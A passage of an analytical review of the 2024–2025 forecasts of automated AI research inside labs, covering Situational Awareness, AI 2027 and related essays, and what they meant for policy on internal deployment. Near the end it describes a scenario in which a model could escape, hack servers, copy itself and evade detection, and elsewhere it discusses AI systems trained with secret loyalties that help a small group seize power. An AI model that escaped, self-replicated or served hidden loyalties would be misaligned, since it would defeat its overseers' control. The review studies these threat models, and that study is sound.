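# The 2024–2025 forecasts of automated AI research inside labs, and what policy took from them

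## What the forecasts were and what they share

In 2024 and 2025 a small group of forecasters, some of them former staff of AI companies, published long, detailed predictions about AI over the next few years. The two most widely read were Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Both predicted that AI systems would soon do AI research inside the companies that build them, and that progress would then speed up sharply. This mattered to policy because the most important systems may then be ones that nobody outside the company has seen, in which case a government that watches only the products on sale would miss them.

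### How a model gets from training to the public

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time. Their engineers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks such as writing and testing software. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Training often has no clear end date because engineers keep updating the model with new data.

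Staff at an AI company usually start working with a model before any customer sees it. Internal deployment means a company's use of an AI system it built, whether or not it ever releases that system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use can differ from customer use. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

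Authors disagree about how much the term covers. Kwon and Casper apply it only to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), who expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, do the same in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this definition leaves out models that a company both sells and uses for its own research. The objection seems right, because a developer can keep using a model to work on its training code after the model goes on sale.

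Before releasing a model, companies typically add safeguards such as content filters and training to refuse harmful requests. For some models, this step comes late or not at all. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a web summary of the model's documentation. Six weeks later, on April 7, the company published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, but did not put the model on general sale. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. Anthropic withheld it because it was skilled at finding exploitable flaws in widely used software. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had meanwhile been using it widely.

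Many safety rules take effect only at release. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is too late to prevent some harms. Thieves can copy a powerful model's weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals its developer did not intend. Testing just before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. METR still supported pre-release tests to catch misuse by customers, but it argued that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens are a better comparison than consumer products, since they need strong security long before anyone has a product. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product law, under which a company's obligations begin when it sells what it has developed.

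The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best system in internal use and the best one the public can use. This gap can grow even if the delay before public release stays constant. If the public always gets a model three months after the staff do, it is three months of progress behind at the ordinary pace of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI assistance has made overall progress about five times as fast by June 2027, so the same delay would leave the public about fifteen months of ordinary progress behind.

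METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The claim that nobody outside the labs has seen such models is therefore too strong for 2026, although access for one evaluator is far from public knowledge.

### What it means to automate AI research

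An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do a human AI researcher's job of choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. *AI 2027* divides the development of such a system into stages. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the intellectual work of AI research, including judging which experiments are worth running. The distinction matters for the forecast because superhuman coding alone makes the fictional company's algorithmic progress only about four times as fast.

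That "four times" is an AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments as well as time spent thinking. It leaves out the gains from buying more computing power, which Kokotajlo and colleagues put at about half of all progress, so a multiplier of ten in their scenario speeds up overall progress only fivefold.

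An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems improve AI systems. Aschenbrenner opens his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) with I. J. Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines, and an explosion would follow. Aschenbrenner's own argument requires only systems that are good at AI research, rather than a machine superior to people at everything, and he leaves robotics and laboratory biology for later.

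This process runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI loosely means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, though authors set the threshold differently. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work.

### The texts and their authors

Three texts form the main line:

- August 2021: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a blog post that imagines each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn.
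- June 2024: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could follow within about a year.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through an intelligence explosion to two alternative endings.

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen, graduated first in his class in 2021 and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was responsible for keeping future superhuman systems under control. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. An online encyclopedia entry, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts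 the fund at more than $1.5 billion in 2025. His financial stake in the forecast is a reason to check his arithmetic, but also a sign that he believed it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the essay relied on a good deal of speculation, but recommended it as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were discussing, which may have mattered more to officials in Washington.

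Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wrote *AI 2027* with four co-authors. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard who had held an AI policy fellowship. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it readable.

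*What 2026 Looks Like* is the forerunner of *AI 2027*, with a similar method and an author in common, Kokotajlo. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He worked this way to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as storytellers usually do. He also expected reality to depart from the story quickly.

Events departed from the post less than Kokotajlo expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with foreseeing training runs that cost $100 million, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason in writing before they answer. When Collier went through the post with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo also counted the arrival of useful AI assistants as a correct prediction. He conceded that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and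 that the flood of AI propaganda he described had mostly failed to appear. Some dates were also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander's announcement of the scenario, notes that the chip controls came in late 2022, while the post had predicted them for mid-2024.

This is an impressive record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, and it explains part of the attention that *AI 2027* received. But it gives only limited support to the later forecast. The graders were the author, a co-author and an interviewer who found the predictions "frighteningly accurate". More importantly, the post stops in 2026, before any automated researcher appears, so its accuracy shows that Kokotajlo was good at extrapolating from chatbots to agents but does not test the intelligence explosion that *AI 2027* predicts.

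### Five shared claims

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team differ on plenty of details, but they have five claims in common.

1. AI research is one of the first jobs that AI automates. A lab researcher reads papers, thinks of an experiment, writes the code and interprets the result, all on a computer, so a system could do this work while still being unable to load a dishwasher.
2. Automating AI research greatly speeds up AI progress. Aschenbrenner expects a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, so that improvements human staff would have reached in 2037 might arrive in 2028.
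3. The company uses its strongest systems internally before anyone else can. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 for its own research while its customers make do with the previous one.
4. The public and most of government learn late. OpenBrain in the scenario has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before "deployment", but defines the word to mean external deployment only, so London hears nothing.
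5. Rivalry and theft push everyone to hurry. A lab with a lead of a year or two can afford to spend some months on safety, but if China steals the weights and the lead shrinks to a month or two, that time is gone, as Aschenbrenner warns in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024).

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The second is probably the most contestable, because even a hundred million automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. Aschenbrenner himself considers this the most important bottleneck. The third could be true without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview when the public could not, but it published a description of the model within six weeks, which doesn't fit the fourth claim well.

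The fourth and fifth also support conflicting policies. People who worry that the public learns too late will want companies to disclose more about their internal systems, while those who worry about Chinese espionage will want them to restrict access, vet staff and publish less. METR, which favours disclosure, acknowledges that transparency sometimes weakens security. *Situational Awareness* raises both concerns, so an official who acts on one could work against the other.

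### Exposure, resemblance and influence

An official can praise a forecast, or a law can resemble it, without the forecast having shaped policy. Praise, resemblance and influence each require a different kind of evidence.

Exposure means that an official read the forecast, or at least heard its argument, which an interview or a public remark can establish. Resemblance means that a document contains the same idea as the forecast, which anyone can check by comparing the two. Influence means that the document would have been different without the forecast. A senator might read *AI 2027* and then vote for a bill on internal AI models that staff had finished drafting months before. That would be exposure and resemblance, with no influence on the text of the bill. Conversely, an adviser who has read the scenario might get a clause into a bill whose sponsor has never heard of *AI 2027*.

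Good evidence that the forecasts influenced policy is hard to find. It could be a drafter's account of where a provision came from, or a clause that changed between drafts soon after a forecast appeared. A provision could also be traced to a forecast if it used an idea that no earlier text contained, but the forecasts' central ideas have too many possible sources for that. In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*, METR published its case against relying on pre-release tests. AI companies were also making announcements. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". A legislator who believed Altman would have had enough reason to ask about internal systems without reading a forecast.

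Policy circles also contributed ideas to the forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments or AIs and decide what happens next. They also took comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance specialists. If one of those specialists later writes a policy paper that resembles the scenario, the shared ideas may have originated with the specialist.

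## Situational Awareness and the essays that argued the case

To date AGI and superintelligence, Aschenbrenner first extends the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 until it reaches a system that can do an AI researcher's job. He then argues that a company would run enough copies of this system to make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast. In the opening pages of *Situational Awareness*, he lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Outsiders can check his trend lines but have to take his word for what lab staff were saying in private.

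### Getting to an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. One OOM is a factor of ten, so five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. If a new method lets engineers train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises by one OOM, even without new hardware.

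In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner starts from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. GPT-4's training used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing power as GPT-2's had four years earlier, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added another one or two. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. For the four years to the end of 2027, he expected two or three more orders of magnitude from hardware and about two from algorithms. He takes the higher total of five, which would mean another 100,000-fold increase and another jump in ability of the same size. By AGI he means roughly the models this jump would produce, which would be as smart as experts with doctorates and able to work alongside people as colleagues.

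The count leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", the removal of obvious handicaps. Early language models had to answer maths problems immediately, and they did much better once users had them write out the steps first. He also cites METR's tests of longer tasks, on which the raw GPT-4 model scored 5 percent, the version OpenAI released scored 20 percent, and a later version with better training and tools scored nearly 40 percent, all without a new underlying model. He expected more gains of this kind to turn chatbots into agents that could work on a problem for days or weeks.

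Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. One weak point is the comparison with schoolchildren, which describes past models vividly, but nobody has measured how many OOMs separate a good student from a good researcher. Another is data, which Aschenbrenner raises himself. Labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out" unless they found a way round this. He guessed that they would, perhaps by having models practise on problems, much as AlphaGo improved by playing Go against itself.

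### A hundred million researchers

The second step depends on AI research being work that a computer can do from start to finish. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner adds that the work is easier than it sounds, since some of the biggest breakthroughs of the previous decade were very simple. One was to add a neural network layer's input back to its output. AI researchers also know their own job better than any other, so they are well placed to train a model to do it.

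According to a footnote, if AI research is easier to automate than laboratory biology, an intelligence explosion might come before any scare over AI helping someone build a biological weapon. That would be awkward for governments that expect some warning, because many people assume such a scare will be the first sign of AI's danger.

Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers a company could run in 2027 by calculating how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) its chips could process, then converting that number into human thinking time. The table gives his inputs for this calculation and the two he uses later to estimate how much progress those researchers would make.

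| Input | Aschenbrenner's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models in 2027 | Tens of millions, measured in Nvidia A100s | Projection from the growth of computing clusters |
| Cost of a chip | $1 an hour | Rough 2024 cost |
| Price of output | $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, or 33,000 tokens per dollar | GPT-4 Turbo's price, which he assumes will hold for far better models |
| Speed of human thought | 100 tokens a minute | His guess, from internal monologue |
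| Chips kept for experiments | Half | Assumption |
| Normal algorithmic progress | 0.5 OOMs a year | Measurements on image recognition, weaker ones on language |
| Speed-up from automation | Tenfold | Judgment |

Situational Awareness assumes "tens of millions" of chips, and 30 million would reproduce its total. At $1 per chip-hour and 33,000 tokens per dollar, they would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 in an hour, so the chips would match about 167 million people, which the essay rounds to 200 million. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 83 million people, which the essay gives as 100 million. With only 10 million chips, half of them still kept for experiments, the answer would be about 28 million.

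The price is the boldest of these assumptions. Aschenbrenner defends it by noting that GPT-4 cost about as much to use as GPT-3 had at its release, despite being far better. He also says that the exact numbers hardly matter, which is true for the headcount. If an automated researcher cost ten times the assumed price per token and needed ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the total would fall to about 830,000, still more than a thousand times the few hundred researchers at a leading lab in 2024.

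Aschenbrenner is less careful about speed. He assumes that each copy starts at about five times human speed and that a company can replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. This gives him about a million researchers working at 100 times human speed. But at five times human speed, 100 million human equivalents are only 20 million copies, and dividing those by 125 gives 160,000. The error makes little difference to his argument.

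### Where the tenfold speed-up comes from

At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year and gain five OOMs in a decade. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, they would deliver those five OOMs in one year. That is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from a system already as good as an expert.

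The half-OOM figure has held up well. It comes mainly from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, where researchers published most of their methods. Epoch AI found a similar trend for language models, with wider error bars. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, ranging from slightly under threefold to about fourfold a year. One is Epoch AI's and may be the same work that Aschenbrenner used, so it may not be independent confirmation.

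The tenfold speed-up is much less well supported, because no step in the calculation produces the number ten. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine a hundred million copies of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive OpenAI researcher, and says that a tenfold gain from a million times as much effort "seems conservative if anything". Taken literally, those figures mean that each tenfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Even that modest return would be too high if extra researchers added nothing beyond some point.

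Others have since reached similar totals, also by judgment. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median of about six orders of magnitude for the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as arguments that depend on software progress, and adds that only a handful of people truly understand how significant that progress is. Researchers use formal models of the feedback from software to research to try to replace these judgments with an estimate.

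### The bottlenecks and his replies

#### Computing power for experiments

Adding a hundred million automated researchers would not add any chips, so they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why he expects a million times the research effort to produce only ten times the progress. His forecast depends on the automated researchers getting ten times as much out of the same chips.

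In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for thinking that automated researchers could make better use of a lab's limited computing power. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, and the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. By the late 2020s, "small" would mean the size of GPT-4, and a lab's cluster could run 100,000 experiments of that size in a year. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Better intuition would save more. An intern at one lab told him that a senior researcher could already predict the results of the many experiments the intern proposed. Every gain in efficiency would also free chips for further experiments.

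This is a reasonable case for some speed-up, but the evidence for a tenfold gain is thin. The colleagues' estimate reaches ten only at its upper end, and the rest of the case is anecdotes about the way good human researchers work.

Aschenbrenner found his friend James Bradbury's version of the objection perhaps the most compelling. There are at least tens of thousands of academic machine-learning researchers. If more research effort sped up progress so dramatically, they should be contributing a great deal to the frontier, but perhaps a thousand people inside the labs do most of the work that matters. Bradbury thinks this is because academics don't have enough computing power.

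Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are good enough to count, and that until recently most of them were not working on language models at all. Those who were lacked the labs' knowledge of how to train frontier models. They didn't know which problems mattered, and they compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines, so nobody could tell whether a claimed improvement was real. Automated researchers inside a lab would have this knowledge and work much faster. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, but did not seem to be pulling ahead on algorithms.

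The reply weakens Bradbury's evidence without refuting his conclusion. Academics lack both computing power and inside knowledge, so their small contribution can't show which shortage is to blame. The Google comparison could help separate the two, but it relies on a rumour. If Aschenbrenner is right that specialists at good universities couldn't tell which problems the labs were working on, a government office that relied on published research would have had no better idea.

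#### Tasks that resist automation

A lab might automate most of a researcher's job and find that the remaining work limits how fast research goes. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly, people would still need their usual time for the other 30 percent, and research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90 percent.

Aschenbrenner thinks economists are right about this effect in the economy as a whole, but his argument concerns only one small occupation. People could go on getting haircuts in the ordinary way while AI research raced ahead. He also expects uneven abilities. By the time a system is as good as a person at the hardest part of the job, it will be far better than any person at coding. His best guess is a delay of a couple of years, and he offers a slower timetable:

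- 2026–27: systems that work almost like engineers but have blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
- 2027–28: systems that can do more than 90 percent of the job make it at least three times as fast.
- 2028–29: full automation brings the tenfold speed-up, and superintelligence follows.

This timetable is easier to defend than the headline forecast of AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. It also matters more to a government, because it includes a year or two in which anyone able to observe research inside the labs would see it speeding up.

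#### Ideas getting harder to find

Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort. One worry is that even a hundred million automated researchers would therefore only keep progress going at its old rate. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on economic growth models, calls this a "knife-edge assumption" because the extra effort would have to match the extra difficulty almost exactly. He estimates that a leading lab might need a few thousand researchers to sustain the trend for another four years, far fewer than a hundred million.

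Progress could also surge briefly and then slow. To judge whether it would, Aschenbrenner compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast research teams grew. Algorithmic efficiency rose by half an order of magnitude a year, or a hundredfold in four years, while the relevant staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a company run a hundred times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, each gain provides more than enough researchers for the next. Even if it did not, he argues, the one-time increase in research effort would be large enough to improve algorithms by several orders of magnitude before progress slowed.

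The comparison has a serious gap, because some of the progress he credits to a larger staff may have come from larger experiments. By his own account, the computing power used to train frontier models was also growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or a hundredfold in four years. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, staff would multiply while the number of chips stayed roughly the same, and the past record provides little evidence about that situation. His fallback argument, the one-time surge, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

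He also argues that another five orders of magnitude of efficiency are probably physically possible, since that would only repeat the previous decade's gains and human brains learn from far less data than language models do. Twenty-five would be absurd, because training a GPT-4-level model would then take fewer than about ten operations. He considers an overnight explosion implausible and expects that the step from automated researchers to superintelligence would most likely take about a year, though it might take a few years or only a few months.

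### Secrecy, China and "The Project"

The intelligence explosion would make the theft of model weights much more dangerous. A government that stole the weights of an automated researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that this scenario perhaps keeps him up at night more than any other.

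Aschenbrenner thought the theft of algorithmic secrets was a more immediate threat than the theft of model weights. Weights would matter once AGI existed, but labs were already developing the methods for building it, and in June 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He estimated that the secrets would be worth as much to China as having ten to a hundred times its computing power. American export controls, by comparison, raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offers any chance of preventing theft by the most capable states.

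To stop a determined state from stealing AI secrets, Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and physical security like that of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances, accept constant monitoring and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. Few technology workers have experienced such conditions. Companies could immediately adopt the practices of secretive trading firms, but only government could supply the rest. He concedes that these measures would slow research. A lab that went 10 percent slower than its rivals would lose out, but he argues that the country does better at 90 percent of full speed with its secrets safe than at full speed with everything stolen.

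Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent for secrecy is Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement of graphite. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish it, and German scientists, who had made a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water and never built a bomb. But Fermi's secret was a single result. The research organisation RAND notes in a report on protecting algorithmic insights that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it much harder to contain than a file of weights. Aschenbrenner answers that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough.

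*The Free World Must Prevail* explains why he considers the lead important. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, and compares the likely result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. China could compete by building faster and stealing algorithms. It could already make chips with a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

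In the same chapter he dismisses the idea that China would lack the unwritten know-how to use what it stole. He argues that Chinese labs can already run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the algorithmic recipe in an hour-long call. This fits awkwardly with his answer to Bradbury, where he says academics fall behind because they lack a large body of detailed knowledge. Both claims can be true, since a Chinese lab has engineering experience that a university does not. Still, he seems to treat the knowledge inside labs as much harder to acquire when he is explaining the weakness of academics than when he is warning about spies.

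Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China fanciful while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He wants the United States to build a lead of about two years, long enough to allow a six-month delay for safety in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race. But China would have every reason to act before then, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that states would have a strong incentive to disable each other's computing clusters while they still could.

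In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to make Washington react as it did to Covid in March 2020, late and clumsily but on an enormous scale. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join a coalition modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their nuclear work.

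In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the government-led AI project that Aschenbrenner predicts the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That overstates it somewhat, because Aschenbrenner expects contracts or a joint venture, with labs working with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he spends much of the chapter explaining why the government ought to take charge. He argues that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the state, and that a startup under commercial pressure could not be trusted to slow down when safety required it.

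The atomic bomb may also be a poor analogy for AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the chapter, looks for a hard step that the United States could stop China from reproducing. Cognitive scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work, seems a bad candidate, because a few engineers at the author's company built an effective version in a few months. A secret government project makes less sense if most of the ingredients are that easy to build.

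Public disclosure has almost no place in the plan. Aschenbrenner regards licensing and safety standards as a category error, since officials who spend years writing careful evaluations could not keep up with a situation that changes every week. The government would know what the labs had because it would be running them. He does want some checks, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge, whereas Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Everyone else would know less than before, because labs would publish nothing important, their staff would work behind locked doors, and openly available models would trail the best by a couple of years.

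Aschenbrenner's remedy closes the gap between the labs and a small part of the government but widens the gap between the labs and the public. On his premise that the greatest danger is a rival catching up, every published detail about an internal system is a possible leak. He rejects a pause for the same reason in *Parting Thoughts*, where he also admits that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong.

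### Amodei's country of geniuses

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a much more optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It avoids the term AGI and describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The system could use a computer as a remote worker does and spend days or weeks on a task. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

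"Machines of Loving Grace" mainly adds an account of what would limit its "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Extra intelligence stops helping when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei lists the speed of the physical world (such as the time cells take to grow), missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still believes more talented researchers could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, because a tiny number of people have made most of them and often could have made them years earlier.

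Aschenbrenner reaches the same factor for AI research, and both men get it by judgment. Amodei is more doubtful that intelligence can build on itself without limit, and names hardware and existing software among the things that slow it down. The two nearly agree on foreign policy. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, deny its rivals chips and then offer those rivals a share of the benefits. However, he relies on close cooperation between companies and governments rather than a merged national project. He has an interest in this arrangement, since he heads a company that would stay independent under it.

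In January 2026, Amodei returned to the "country of geniuses", which he had first used to describe faster medicine, in an argument addressed to policymakers. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his 2024 definition and applies it to the risks. Fortune (2026) reported his view that such a system could appear within one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

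### A few people with exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025, examines how someone could use AI to seize power, a danger Aschenbrenner mentions mainly as a reason for government control. A person who seizes power normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that a lab's chief executive would no longer need staff to cooperate once AI had replaced most of them. Davidson and colleagues extend the point to heads of state and military commanders.

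"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and later systems might inherit that loyalty if it helped to build them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Automated research could lead to this third situation. If it pushed a lab's private systems far ahead of publicly available ones in a few months, whoever controlled the private systems would have abilities that no court, legislature or rival company could match.

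Davidson and colleagues therefore give different advice. They want companies to tell outsiders what their systems can do and how those systems are used, audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. They also warn against concentrating AI development in a single project unless other risks make it necessary. Like Aschenbrenner, they want strong security, because a thief or an insider could plant a secret loyalty. But they would not accept keeping the work secret from everyone outside a narrow chain of command, and they would want many more checks on "The Project" than he describes.

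### Why use in the world could set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture that these essays share. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but as tools that people gradually learned to use. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Narayanan illustrates the sequence in a set of slides, with language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the product, and people who make simple apps for themselves as the early adopters.

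Progress inside a lab directly affects only the first of these. According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. Test scores can mislead on this point, because a model that passes a professional exam shows that methods have improved, but the exam leaves out most of what makes someone useful at work. Stephens, in a post also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes the essay's outline, which describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents and misuse.

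The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't require AI progress to stall. Interest in the essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that readers persuaded by the release might have misunderstood the argument. Better models are compatible with slow change if people and organisations still take a long time to use them.

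Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that adoption is slow is weakest against Aschenbrenner's argument about automated AI research, because a lab can use its own model the day it is built, without signing a sales contract, getting a regulator's approval or persuading a cautious customer. Aschenbrenner started with AI research partly for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that high scores on coding tests don't prove that a model can do the whole research job.

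The argument is much stronger against the chapters on China. A lead of a year or two becomes a military advantage only if armed forces can test new weapons, factories can mass-produce them and commanders trust them enough to change their plans. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could solve robotics and run the factories, and that hacking alone might disable an enemy. If he is wrong, governments could still have years to respond after an intelligence explosion inside a lab, which would remove much of the case for an emergency project in 2027.

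## AI 2027 and the scenarios told month by month

Aschenbrenner expected a few companies to hold the most capable AI systems while everyone else fell behind. *AI 2027* tells a similar story with dates, so readers can see who knows about OpenBrain's best system in any given month. For most of 2027 in the scenario, only a few hundred people and a foreign intelligence service know about it.

| System | In use inside OpenBrain | What the public gets | Who else knows |
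|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The model itself, early 2026 | The government, which has OpenBrain's assurance that it refuses malicious requests |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nothing | 50 American officials, and Chinese spies |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A smaller version, July 2027 | The President and his advisers; a remaining spy; close allies from August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A newspaper story, October 2027 | Chinese intelligence, which has seen the plans |

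### Agent-1, Agent-2 and danger as a reason for silence

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. The company trains Agent-1 to be good at AI research above all, because its executives want to automate as much of their own work as they can before anyone else does. Staff use the model for some months before OpenBrain releases it to the public, which it does because competitors' products have caught up with Agent-0, the model it was selling. OpenBrain releases new models in late 2026 and July 2027 for the same reason, when its rivals have just closed the gap or seem about to. The quality of the models on sale therefore depends largely on how good the second-best company is, and customers can infer little from it about the best one.

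By January 2027 OpenBrain is far enough ahead to keep Agent-2 to itself. The safety team has found that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides against a release. AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes this decision, and adds that the company wants to concentrate on internal research anyway and has no particular reason to launch a product, because further training is still improving the model.

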